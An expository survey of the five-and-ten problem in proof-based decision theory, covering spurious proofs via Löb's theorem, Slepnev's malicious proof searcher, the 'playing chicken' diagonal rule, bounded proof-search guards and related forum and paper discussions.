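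Knowing the outcome causes no contradiction in the one-line world that always returns 10. The agent proves U=10 in a few lines, and then "A=1 implies U=10" and "A=2 implies U=10". Both conditionals hold whichever action the agent takes, because their "then" part is true. In any world, once the agent has proved a value for U, it can prove that every action leads to that value. If it also proves a different payoff for some action, as it does from the code of the five-and-ten problem, it can prove that it does not take that action. In the one-line world it finds no second payoff, so it refutes no action and can choose either. Nesov accordingly treats the agent's choice as not controlling the outcome when the agent can obtain the value of U.

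### Why the other actions seem to have coherent consequences

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem returns 1. It can prove "A=2 implies U=1000", yet, as Nesov points out, U=1000 is inconsistent with the theory, since S proves that U is 1,000,000. The agent has therefore worked out the consequences of A=2, which is impossible. It can also infer that if A=2, the predictor expected it to take both boxes, the big box is empty, and the small one holds 1,000. These statements are as coherent as any description of a real situation.

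The consequences of A=2 fit together because the agent cannot tell that the situation is impossible. Most of the conditionals it compares are true only because their "if" parts are false, but it cannot prove which ones. To derive a contradiction from A=2, it would have to prove that A is not 2, and by the arguments above a consistent agent of this kind doesn't do so with time left. Nesov told Sawin that his argument was basically the reason why consequences appear consistent, and a commenter on Slepnev's post wrote that decision-making is all about "lack of logical transparency". The details about the boxes come from the code of `world()` and the assumption that A=2. The facts that conflict with them come from the code of `agent()` and the course of its search, which is not yet finished.

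In 2012 a reader questioned Nesov's claim that an action "normally" cannot have two provable payoffs. The reader asked why the agent should not disprove A=2 by deriving a contradiction from it, which is a standard method of proof. Nesov replied that the agent's method of choosing would then break down, since it could prove any payoff for action 2. He cited the diagonal rule as a guarantee against this. Slepnev had built that rule into the agent of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). If S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it.

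Philosophers often describe the consequences of actions an agent does not take as *counterfactuals*, or as other possible worlds. In Nesov's account, a decision problem does not have to specify these consequences or assign them values. The agent cares only about the actual payoff, U. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that takes the 10 has considered a world where it gets 5, but that world exists only in the conditional "A=1 implies U=5". Sawin thought this resembled the reason "humans don't explode when they try to cross the street".

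The consequences an agent assigns to its actions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gave the example of a world that returns 1,000 if A is 1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose an agent relies on "A=1 implies U=1" and "A=2 implies U=5", so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first because its "if" part is false, and they do not contradict each other, but action 1 would have returned 1,000. The commenter's agent assigns probabilities to statements instead of proving them, and is 99% confident of these two. Slepnev's agent would also find "A=1 implies U=1000" by reading the code of `world()`, so it would take action 1.

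## Valid proofs that lead the agent to a worse action

An agent that acts only on proofs can choose the worse action even if its theory is consistent. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem, an agent stops searching as soon as it has proved a utility U for each action A, where A=1 is taking the 5 and A=2 is taking the 10. If it first proves "A=1 implies U=5" and "A=2 implies U=0", it takes the 5. "A=2" is then false, which makes "A=2 implies U=0" vacuously true. Both conditionals are true and both proofs are valid, but the agent gets 5 when it could have taken the 10.

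A moral argument like "A=2 implies U=0", which holds only because its "if" part is false, is *spurious*. Nesov's proof by contradiction also involved a false promise, 100,000 for action 1, but that one made the action look better instead of worse. The agent can act on a false high promise only if S is inconsistent. Consistency doesn't rule out a false low promise, because the agent then avoids the action, so the "if" part stays false and no contradiction arises.

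Nesov gave a version of this for Newcomb's problem in his 2012 post on predictability. He imagined a contrived but correct inference system whose first theorems are "A=1 implies U=0" and "A=2 implies U=1000". An agent that uses it takes both boxes, which makes both theorems true. Nesov concluded that the system must be "natural" in some sense as well as correct, so that the agent reaches the intended arguments before the spurious ones.

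Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the problem in the five-and-ten case because it searches to its limit and then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. It proves "A=2 implies U=10" from the code of `world()`, and if S is consistent and the limit is large enough, it never proves a second payoff for the same action. An agent that stops at the first adequate argument can still take the worse action, because it acts before it finds the proofs of higher payoffs.

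### Slepnev's malicious proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs could mislead an agent of this kind. Nesov and another forum user, orthonormal, asked for a formal example, which Slepnev (2012) supplied in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent in his example receives a finished proof and checks it. Slepnev had suggested such a "listener" two years earlier, in the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He thought it might be closer to reality than an agent that finds its own proofs, since one can also learn proofs from books on game theory.

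The agent accepts a proof of any statement of the following form, where a is an action and u a payoff:

> A=a implies U=u, and if A is not a, then U is at most u.

A statement like this ranks a at least as high as every other action, so the agent needs only one such statement. The agent returns a if the proof is valid and otherwise tries to solve the problem on its own.

Slepnev first wrote the agent as a program `agent(P)` that takes the proof P as its input. But P has to prove something about `agent(P)`, so it would have to quote itself in full and also contain other text, which is impossible. He therefore introduced a program Q that outputs the proof, because the proof can quote Q's short code without quoting Q's long output.

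```
def world():
    if agent(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that "A=a implies U=u,
            and if A is not a, then U is at most u":
        return a
    else:
        do whatever
```

A is now the output of `agent(Q())`, and U is the output of `world()` as before. Slepnev's statement X, in this notation, is:

> A=1 implies U=5, and if A is not 1, then U is at most 5.

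X looks false, because the other bill is worth 10. Q searches proofs of any length in S until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. X and Q refer to each other, which is possible by the same technique that lets a program contain a description of its own code.

The agent takes the 5, for the following reasons:

1. Suppose S proves X. Then Q eventually finds a proof of X and returns it.
2. The proof is valid and has the required form, with a=1 and u=5, so the agent returns 1.
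3. `world()` therefore returns 5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is vacuously true because A is 1. So X is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 depend only on the code of the three programs, so S can reproduce them. S therefore proves "box X implies X".
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves X.
6. Q finds a proof of X, the agent accepts it, and the agent takes the 5.

S does not have to assume its own consistency in this argument, and it proves nothing false. One reader first suspected that a theory that proves X must be unsound, but then saw that the second half of X is true whenever A is 1, whatever U is.

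A different searcher could make the agent take any other action. Suppose the agent can also burn all the bills (action 4), which pays 0, and Q searches for a proof of "A=4 implies U=0, and if A is not 4, then U is at most 0". The same six steps show that the agent burns the bills. Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot use just any proof searcher, even one that returns only valid proofs. Requiring a proof does not remove the problem, because X is provable as well as true. In the 2010 discussion, a reply to the example of the agent that is 99% confident of two misleading conditionals had instead attributed the problem to the difference between true statements and provable ones.

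Nesov's comment on Slepnev's post explained that Q is dangerous because it rejects every natural argument and accepts only the spurious one, and because the agent acts on what Q finds. An ordinary searcher accepts any proof that settles the matter. Together, Q's selectivity and the agent's reliance on it ensure that if X is provable, it is true, which is what Löb's theorem requires. Nesov found it striking that this selectivity was enough to make the spurious proof exist, since one might expect Q to search forever.

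Q is very slow because it goes through all proofs in order. Slepnev asked whether a program could construct the proof directly, and a reader sketched a program that would write it in three parts. The first part would prove that X is true if the program's output is a valid proof of X, the second would prove that the output is such a proof, and the third would conclude X.

### How a spurious proof can be the shorter one

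Q is malicious by design, but Slepnev was more troubled by the possibility that a designer could build a bad searcher by accident. Suppose `world()` runs a long, complicated computation before it returns 10. To prove "A=2 implies U=10", the agent has to establish how that computation ends, which could take millions of lines if there is no shortcut. The proof of X doesn't get longer, because it only has to show that the agent takes the 5 and never deals with the branch that returns 10.

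The spurious proof can therefore be much shorter than the natural one. Slepnev imagined a designer who makes the agent look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs. This could lead the agent to take the 5, even though it looks like a harmless way to save time.

He also considered a case in which the long computation ends with a payoff of 0 instead of 10. The agent may take the 5 because of the same spurious proof, but now 5 is the right choice. An observer who saw only the agent's actions and payoffs could not tell that it had chosen well for a bad reason.

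### The version in *Embedded Agency*

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for its own proofs. It spends some time on sentences of the form

> A=1 implies U=x, and A=2 implies U=y,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. (They label the actions 5 and 10, after the bills.) If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it returns 1. Otherwise, it returns 2 when the search ends.

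There are nine sentences of this form, and the agent acts on only three of them:

| x | y | What happens if the agent acts on a proof of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | It takes the 5 and receives 5, so the sentence is true |
| 10 | 0 | It takes the 5 and receives 5, so the sentence is false |
| 10 | 5 | It takes the 5 and receives 5, so the sentence is false |

Demski and Garrabrant show that if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5. One would expect the agent to find no proof and take the 10 by default. A sound theory proves neither of the sentences with x=10 here, and it seems that it shouldn't prove the remaining one either, since taking the 10 does not pay 0.

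Let P be the sentence "A=1 implies U=5, and A=2 implies U=0". Suppose S proves P. With enough time, the agent finds a proof and returns 1, so U is 5 and "A=2" is false, which makes both halves of P true. S can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "box P implies P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent then finds the proof and takes the 5. Searching for longer does not correct the error, and an agent that runs out of time before finding the proof takes the 10.

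*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a later forum post, simplifies the example. An agent can drink coffee, which is worth 1, or destroy itself, which is worth minus 100. It follows the rule "if I can prove that I will destroy myself, I will do so; otherwise, I will drink coffee". The agent would destroy itself if it could prove that it will, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The post argues that the agent goes wrong because proving one will do something is not a good reason to do it.

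The agent with the two bills follows the same rule, though less obviously. The code of `world()` already yields "A=2 implies U=10", so "A=2 implies U=0" can hold only if A is not 2. P is therefore equivalent to "A=1", and the agent takes the 5 if it can prove that it will take the 5. It knows its action before it acts, yet S remains consistent because the agent then does what it has proved. Two FairBots cooperate in a similar way, but the statement that becomes true in their case is good for both players.

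### Whether the agent is rigged

Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated". The agent can easily prove the natural sentence, with x=5 and y=10. But because x is not greater than y, the agent keeps searching for a reason to take the 5.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* uses this point to challenge the step from "S proves P" to "the agent takes the 5". It considers two designs. In the first, the agent stops at the first proof it finds that ranks the two actions, and takes the better one. Even if S proves P, the agent may first find a proof that favours the 10. To rule this out, S would have to prove that a statement with a proof never has a shorter disproof, which it cannot do in general. "Box P implies P" then has no obvious proof, and Löb's theorem does not apply. In the second design, the agent searches only for a proof of P. S does prove "box P implies P",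 but the post treats the result as uninteresting because such an agent either takes the 5 or searches forever, and so would never take the 10.

The objection is correct for an agent that stops at any ranking. Slepnev made the same point in 2012 to a reader who wanted to apply Löb's theorem to such an agent. But the agent in *Embedded Agency* works differently. It looks for proofs of three sentences, and a proof of any of them leads it to take the 5. Finding a proof of one before another therefore cannot change its action, and S can show this without assuming its own consistency. The agent's search is also finite, and it takes the 10 if it finds none of these proofs. The search still treats the two options unequally, since only an argument for the 5 can end it early.

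In Slepnev's example, the agent would accept a valid proof in favour of either action. But Q is biased because it looks only for X, so no other proof can end its search before it finds X.

One reply to the forum post argued that the five-and-ten problem does not depend on a particular algorithm, but asks what an agent could be thinking in a world where it takes the 5. Examining that world usually requires deliberately breaking the algorithm, in a way that may be instructive. The post's author answered that his doubt was about the use of Löb's theorem, which the reply had not addressed. Still, the reply explains why a lopsided agent might be worth studying.

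In the comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant gave an example in which the spurious argument comes through another agent. A reader had proposed an agent that leaves a tiny chance of taking each action, so that it never proves what it will do. This agent tries to prove how its payoff depends on p, the probability that it takes the 10. In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, the payoff is 5+5p.

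Garrabrant gave the agent a twin with the same code and the same choice, and supposed that both receive 0 if they choose differently. Because the twins act alike, the agent can prove that its payoff is 5+5p. But if it also proves that its twin takes the 5, it can prove that its payoff is 5−5p, because taking the 10 would pay 0. The proposal didn't specify what the agent should do with two conflicting answers, so Garrabrant assumed that it takes the 5. A proof that both twins take the 5 would then lead both to take it, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent is therefore misled by a proof about its twin's action, even though it disregards proofs about its own.

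The reader replied that each twin has its own tiny chance of acting differently, so neither can prove that they act alike. This blocks the argument as Garrabrant stated it. The argument also depends on his choosing the 5 as the default, which biases the agent much as the list of three sentences does in *Embedded Agency*.

### Searches that stop

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but most agents in this literature stop searching at some point. If the shortest proof of P in S is longer than any the agent checks, the agent never learns that S proves P. One might therefore object that the theorem is irrelevant to real searches.

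This objection doesn't apply to Slepnev's example, because Q has no length limit and the agent only has to check the proof that Q returns. Since S proves X, Q will eventually find a proof and stop, even if it takes an enormous time.

The agent in *Embedded Agency* does have a limit on its proof search, so the ordinary form of Löb's theorem is not quite enough. S can show only that if P has a proof short enough for the agent to find, then P is true. Concluding that such a proof exists requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem, like Critch's, which applies when the limit is large enough. The objection does hold for agents with small limits, which may well take the 10.

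### The order of search

Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent without the lopsided rule. It looks for any proof of what the two actions lead to, then takes the better action according to that proof. Its choice depends on the order of its search.

Suppose the agent shuffles the nine sentences into a list and searches for a proof of each in turn, up to a generous length limit. If P is first, the agent can't prove any other sentence before it has searched for a proof of P. A short enough proof of P would lead the agent to take the 5 and make P true, so the Löb argument applies. If the natural sentence is first, the agent soon proves it and takes the 10. P comes first in one shuffle in nine, even though nothing in the design favours the 5.

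An agent that searches proofs in order of length should do better in the original problem. The natural sentence has a very short proof, which only requires reading `world()`, so Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent takes the 10. But they add that replacing `world()` with a program that provably does the same thing but is harder to predict can change this. As in Slepnev's variant, the natural proof then gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the shortest proof will be spurious. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* is more cautious, saying that the correct proof will probably come first in simple cases, but that this is not guaranteed and the risk grows as the world becomes more complicated.

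Turning this into a theorem is difficult. Orthonormal asked whether a world could be written so that an agent that searches proofs in order of length is certain to find a particular spurious proof first, and Slepnev replied that he did not know. For such an agent, "box X implies X" has the problem described above, because a proof favouring another action may come earlier.

A reader, gRR, made several attempts to get around this. In one, `world()` itself searches for moral arguments. If the first one it finds is not the intended spurious argument, it chooses a payoff that makes the argument it found false. gRR reasoned that no other argument could come first, because S would then have proved a falsehood. Slepnev replied that the agent cannot assume that S is sound, because soundness would imply consistency.

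The reader then changed `world()` so that it first searches for a proof of the spurious argument. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for any other action. Löb's theorem now applies, because the argument is true whenever `world()` finds a proof of it. But the theorem applies whatever the agent does, so `world()` always finds the proof and never reaches the line that pays 10. Every agent in this world does best by taking action 1, so the example does not show an agent being misled, as the reader acknowledged. In another version, `world()` searched for proofs in a stronger theory, PA together with the statement that PA is consistent. Slepnev used a counterexample to question one step of the proof. An agent that searches for proofs by length could plausibly be misled in a complicated world, but these discussions do not prove it.

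Even where a search by length does find the shortest proof, that proof may not show what the action is worth. Garrabrant had conjectured a link between the length of proofs and genuine counterfactual consequences, and *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world that tells against it:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        if PA is consistent:
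            return 10
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

The agent returns 1 if PA proves "A=1 implies U=10", and otherwise returns 2. Since PA is presumably consistent, action 1 should give U=10. No ordinary program could decide whether PA proves that statement or whether PA is consistent, so the example assumes that both answers are available.

PA nevertheless has a short proof of "A=1 implies U=0". Suppose A=1. Then PA proves "A=1 implies U=10", because the agent returns 1 only in that case. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves A=1, and therefore U=10. But `world()` returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and `world()` returns 0. If PA is consistent, the agent returns 2 and receives 5. "A=1 implies U=0" is then true only because the agent does not return 1.

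Slepnev's original agent would do no better here by searching for PA proofs up to its limit. If it found "A=1 implies U=10", it would return 1, and PA would again prove its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, the agent never finds that promise, however high its limit. In the five-and-ten problem, the natural promise of 10 has a short proof, which protects the agent from a spurious promise of 0.

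## Making the agent's action unprovable to itself

If S proves two different payoffs for the same action, it also proves that the agent will not take that action. So if S proves an action's natural payoff, it cannot also prove a spurious one unless it proves that the agent will not take the action. The diagonal rule aims to prevent such proofs by having the agent take any action that S proves it will not take. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so if S is sound, no such proof exists.

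Nesov presents the rule as an application of the classic argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If there were such a universal predictor, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so it would not be universal. An agent can do the same to any predictor it can simulate, including its own theory, S. This works even if everything S proves is true, because S then contains no prediction that the agent would contradict.

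### An agent with an oracle

To apply the rule in full, the agent has to know whether S refutes an action by a proof of any length. No ordinary program can decide this in general. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev therefore gave the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that answers in one step whether S proves a given statement. The agent works as follows:

1. For each possible action a in turn, ask whether S proves that A is not a. If it does, return a immediately.
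2. For each possible action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "A=a implies U=u". If there is no such payoff for some action, break down.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev called step 1 "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The rule came from Nesov, who had worded it earlier in 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". A few days before the post, Slepnev had told other researchers about a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gives a much neater result in that setting.

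Slepnev used two lemmas to show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A=1 implies U=1000000" and "A=2 implies U=1000". Both follow from the code of `world()`, whatever the agent's code is.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved "A=1 implies U=42". By Lemma 1, S would then prove two different payoffs for action 1, and so would prove that A is not 1. The agent would therefore return 1 in step 1, and S would have proved something false. The same argument works for action 2.

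So step 2 finds exactly one payoff for each action, and the agent returns 1 and receives 1,000,000. One reader pointed out that a program that always returns 1 would do just as well. Slepnev answered that his agent also works in many other worlds. In the five-and-ten problem it takes the 10, for the same reasons, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma two identical copies of it cooperate. Unlike Slepnev's 2010 agent, this agent doesn't require the designer to choose a length limit. The order in which it looks for payoffs doesn't matter, because there is only one to find for each action.

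Another reader suggested dropping step 1 and having the agent choose the best action among those that S does not refute. This would also keep the agent from acting on a spurious proof of high utility. But if S proved A=1, only action 1 would remain, and the agent would take it regardless of its utility. Nesov objected that such an agent tries to work out what it will do according to the laws of nature, instead of what it should do. The diagonal rule keeps every action in the comparison.

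### Who can know what the agent does

S can verify the run of an agent without an oracle, but not the run of this agent. When the oracle answers "yes", a proof exists and S can check it. When the oracle answers "no", S would have to prove that no proof exists. Doing so would also prove that S is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, and by Gödel's theorem S cannot prove its own consistency. In Newcomb's problem the agent gets past step 1 only after two "no" answers, and S cannot confirm either of them.

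"A=1" is therefore true in this problem, but S does not prove it. If it did, it would also prove that A is not 2, and the agent would return 2. This is a stronger kind of ignorance than the earlier agents had, because S proved their actions but they did not reach the proofs.

Anyone who assumes that S is sound can prove both lemmas, and so knows that the agent returns 1. If S is PA, for example, standard set theory proves that S is sound and can carry out the whole argument. S itself can prove Lemma 1 but not Lemma 2.

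A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objected that any system that proves A=1 and contains ordinary arithmetic also proves that A is not 2. The rule should then make the agent return 2, so the system would have proved a falsehood. The reply was that the agent responds only to proofs in S, while the person analysing the agent works in a different system. The agent could search for proofs in set theory instead, but then set theory would no longer prove A=1, and the person analysing the agent would have to assume that set theory is sound.

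Since S refutes no action, adding "A=2" to S as an axiom causes no contradiction. In the resulting theory, the agent takes both boxes, the big box is empty, and U is 1,000. Nesov first thought that this solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, because it yields a consistent description of what would follow from each action. He later found it less interesting. A designer could get the same effect by replacing the agent, wherever it appears in the world, with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse. But the designer would have to find every part of the world that depends on the agent's action, which was the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

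### When consistency is not enough

Slepnev's post originally said that a refutation of either action would make S inconsistent. A reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. In the comments, he and another reader worked out what follows from a refutation, which depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions. Their calculation assumes that S contains a definition of the oracle, so that S can prove statements about what the agent does after each answer.

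Suppose the agent checks action 1 before action 2, and S proves A≠1. The oracle then answers "yes" to the agent's first question, so the agent returns 1. S can verify this, because the proof exists and the agent's code makes it return 1 when the oracle reports such a proof. S therefore also proves A=1, so S is inconsistent.

Now suppose S proves that A is not 2. The agent reaches the question about action 2 only if the oracle has answered "no" about action 1, which S cannot verify. S can still prove a conditional, in three steps:

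1. By the argument about action 1, if S is consistent, it does not refute action 1.
2. The agent then goes on to ask about action 2, gets the answer "yes" and returns 2.
3. So if S is consistent, A=2.

But S also proves that A is not 2, so S proves its own inconsistency. This is bad, but it doesn't make S inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem so is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is unsound, since its extra axiom is false.

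An agent that uses this strange theory in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes. According to the theory, every statement has a proof, including "A is not 1", so the agent must return 1 after its first question. The theory therefore proves that A is 1, and so that A is not 2. But the oracle reports what the theory actually proves. Because the theory is consistent, it does not refute action 1, and the agent moves on to action 2. The theory does refute action 2, so the agent returns 2 and gets 1,000. If it had checked action 2 first, it would have returned 1 by the same reasoning and got 1,000,000. In both cases it acts before comparing any payoffs.

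With two actions, Lemma 2 therefore requires that S be consistent and not prove its own inconsistency. Soundness guarantees both and is enough for any number of actions.

The rule behaves badly when S contains an error, as the same example shows. Suppose the designer of an agent for the five-and-ten problem worries that it will take action 4, burning all the bills, and so adds "A is not 4" to the axioms. The agent can then prove in one line that it will not burn the bills, and the rule therefore makes it burn them.

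### Guarding a fixed number of steps

Without an oracle, the agent has to stop searching at some point. S then proves that the agent does not take the other actions, so the rule can only ensure that these proofs are too long for the agent to find before it decides. The consistency of S is enough to ensure this here for every action. If the agent found a proof that it does not take some action and then took it, S could verify the whole run and prove that the agent takes that action, so S would be inconsistent.

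Nesov described a version for agents that go through proofs in order of length. In Newcomb's problem, the designer can find the two natural proofs in advance and measure their lengths, because they depend only on `world()`. If the longer one has length L, the agent will have both once it has checked every proof up to length L, so it has to avoid predicting its own action only until then. Before it acts on any moral argument, it runs through the proofs of S for a fixed number of steps, and if it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action.

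Guarding proofs up to length L keeps the agent from learning its action too early, but it does not exclude spurious moral arguments. Suppose L is 200 symbols and S has a 190-symbol proof of "A=1 implies U=0". Together with the natural proof, this refutes action 1, but if joining the two takes 40 symbols, the combined proof could have 430. An agent that guards only proofs of up to 200 symbols would not find it. Nesov therefore extends the guarded part to M steps, enough to check all proofs up to a little more than twice L. If the agent guards all proofs of up to 440 symbols, it finds the combined proof and returns 1, which would make S inconsistent. So if S is consistent, the 190-symbol spurious proof does not exist, and the agent acts on the natural moral arguments.

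A reader, endoself, objected that raising the threshold changes the agent's code, which could lengthen the proofs that the threshold is supposed to cover. Nesov agreed that this was possible. It does not happen in his example, because the natural proofs don't refer to the agent's code. In general, the designer needs a bound on L that still holds after the threshold is raised.

The variant with a separate `predictor()` shows how this could fail. To prove that the predictor's output matches its own, the agent may have to quote its own code, including M. With an alphabet of ten symbols, guarding all proofs of up to 440 symbols takes at least 10⁴⁴⁰ steps. If the code contains this number written out in full, any proof that quotes the code has more than 440 symbols, so it isn't guarded. Writing the number as `10**440` avoids this problem but doesn't show that every world has a suitable threshold.

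### Guarding without a fixed limit

Slepnev proposed another version in 2012, in which the agent sets the threshold itself:

1. Search for moral arguments until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found in step 1. Look through all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ for a refutation of any action. If there is one, take that action.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest payoff from step 1.

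L is the length of whatever the agent has found, natural or spurious. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the agent finds a proof of "A=2 implies U=0". The proof has to include its conclusion, which involves the code of `world()`, so L is probably greater than the length of that code. The natural proof of "A=2 implies U=10" only requires reading the same code, so it is far shorter than 10ᴸ. Combining the two proofs gives a similarly short proof that A≠2. The agent would find that proof in step 2 and return 2, which is impossible if S is consistent. The agent therefore never finds the spurious proof in step 1.

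This protects the agent from some of the worlds that Slepnev had worried about. If the natural proof takes millions of lines and the spurious one has 1,000 symbols, the agent guards all proofs shorter than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, which easily includes the natural proof. The design fails if the natural proof is more than exponentially longer than the spurious one. The agent can then act on the spurious proof because the refutation that would have stopped it is too long. Replacing 10ᴸ with a faster-growing function only increases how long the natural proof must be for the design to fail. Slepnev thought he could probably construct a world where his agent fails, but he had not found one. The agent also searches forever in any world where S proves no payoff for some action.

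One reader asked why the function has to grow so fast, since guarding proofs of up to L+1 symbols would already exclude any moral argument that the agent reaches by first proving it won't take some action. Nesov answered that S could then have two conflicting moral arguments of almost the same length, such as L and L+10, with no good reason to treat the shorter one as the natural one. With the larger guard, any competing argument must be enormously longer. Slepnev thought that L+1 would work well enough in practice, and that the faster growth mainly makes it easier to prove things about the agent.

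In 2023 a forum user who did not know of this work came up with a similar agent. It considers one action at a time and searches proofs in order of length until it finds a payoff for that action. If it finds a refutation of the action first, it takes the action. The user called this "Rosser's trick", after the device Barkley Rosser used to strengthen Gödel's theorem, which also depends on whether a proof or a refutation comes first. If PA is consistent, every refutation of an action is longer than the shortest proof of its payoff. The trick is close to the L+1 guard. It excludes payoffs that follow from an earlier refutation, but not spurious payoffs that the agent proves in some other way, such as with Löb's theorem. The user noted that the agent could search somewhat further for refutations, and later added that Nesov had pointed out the earlier work.

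The same user offered a half-joking version for people, in which a person considers each option in turn and immediately takes any option they conclude they definitely would not take. The user warned people to list the acceptable options first. This is sensible because the rule is harmless only if it never applies, and people often reach false conclusions about what they will do.

### Whether an agent can do without the rule

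*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) argues that nothing else works for a simple class of agents, even though the rule looks like an arbitrary patch. These agents have an oracle but no separate step for refuted actions. For each action a, the agent asks the oracle about possible payoffs one by one in a fixed order, and keeps the first payoff u for which S proves "A=a implies U=u". It then takes the action with the highest kept payoff.

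If S does not refute an action, only the true payoff has a proof, and the agent keeps that payoff. If S refutes the action, every payoff has a proof, and the agent keeps the first one on the list. The order of the lists therefore determines how the agent would respond to a refutation, and S can prove this from the agent's code.

Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem, the list for action 1 starts with 5 and the list for action 2 starts with 0. If S proved that A is not 2, the agent would keep 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so it would take the 5. S can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves that if it proves A is not 2, then A is not 2. By Löb's theorem, S proves that A is not 2, and the agent takes the 5.

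Now suppose that 10 is the highest possible payoff and tops both lists, and that the agent chooses action 2 in a tie. A refutation of action 2 would then lead the agent to keep 10 for action 2 and choose that action. The Löb argument no longer works, and the agent takes the 10 based on the natural moral argument.

Benson-Tilsen proves that this holds in general. The only lists that guarantee the best available payoff in every simple world start with the highest possible payoff for every action, or with a fictitious infinite payoff if there is no highest one. An agent with such lists treats a refuted action as the best one, which amounts to the diagonal rule. With any other lists, there is a world in which the agent avoids some action however high its payoff.

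The argument does not need the lists. Suppose an agent with an oracle would not take action 2 after learning that S refutes it. S can then prove from the agent's code that "if S refutes action 2, then A is not 2". By Löb's theorem, S refutes action 2, and the agent does not take it. This reasoning does not depend on what action 2 yields, so the agent will still take something else even if the world is changed so that action 2 yields a million. An agent that does as well as possible in all simple worlds must therefore respond to a refutation by taking the refuted action.

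This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has finitely many possible actions and a complete oracle for statements of the form "A=a implies U=u".
- It learns about the world only through these statements.
- It halts whatever pattern of answers it might receive, so that S can work out its response to each.
- The payoff depends only on the action, and S proves a payoff for every action.

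The last assumption excludes many worlds that contain other agents with oracles, since S may be unable to prove what those agents do. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that knows only some of what S proves, because such an agent may never learn that S refutes an action. The argument requires the agent to take refuted actions, but the agent doesn't need a separate step for this, and some later decision rules have the same effect without one.

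Despite this result, Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, and there is no straightforward way to extend the rule to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper presents the theorem as slight evidence that agents that know everything their theory implies may have to cripple their self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents that don't know everything their theory implies.

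### Near-copies that cannot recognize each other

Two identical agents with oracles cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because S can easily prove that they act alike. In 2013 a forum contributor pointed out that S may no longer be able to prove this if the agents differ in a detail that should not matter.

Suppose the two agents have the same code except for the order in which they carry out step 1. One asks first whether S refutes cooperating, and the other asks first whether S refutes defecting. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so both agents would get the answer "yes" to their first question. One would cooperate and the other would defect. S can prove this much:

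> If S is inconsistent, the two agents act differently.

A consistent S cannot also prove that the agents act alike, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Nor can it prove that if the first agent cooperates, the second does too. If S were inconsistent, the first would cooperate and the second would defect, so proving this conditional would again let S prove its own consistency. The moral argument that leads identical copies to cooperate is therefore not available to these two agents.

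This can happen even if S is consistent. An outsider may be quite certain that the agents never apply the diagonal rule, but S cannot rule out the case in which they do, and their behaviour in that case is enough to block the proof.

Dai asked whether the agents could avoid the problem if each went through all the theorems of PA and took the first action it saw refuted, instead of checking its actions in a fixed order. The contributor answered that this helps only if PA can prove that both agents would find a refutation of the same action first. Two agents that read the theorems in different orders could still act differently if PA were inconsistent. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, so however the agents are designed, what they would do in that case affects what PA can prove about them.

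Dai had also hoped that a more powerful oracle would make the diagonal rule unnecessary. The agent would look through all theorems of the form "A=a implies that U is at least u", return the action with the highest u, and report an error if there was no highest u. This fails too. If PA proved that the agent reports an error, it would also prove that the agent takes none of the actions, and so it would prove arbitrarily high values of u for every action. There would then be no highest u, and the agent would report an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent reports an error, and the agent does so in every world. Dai did not see how to repair this without something equivalent to the diagonal rule.

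### Predictors weaker than the agent

An agent that hides its action from itself may also hide it from others who would reward it for being predictable. The standard example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor.

The problem arises even without the diagonal rule. The agent can run the predictor's program to find out whether the big box is full. Once the agent knows this, it takes both boxes, because that yields 1,000 more than taking one. A competent predictor therefore leaves the big box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. A weaker agent that could not run the predictor might have received 1,000,000.

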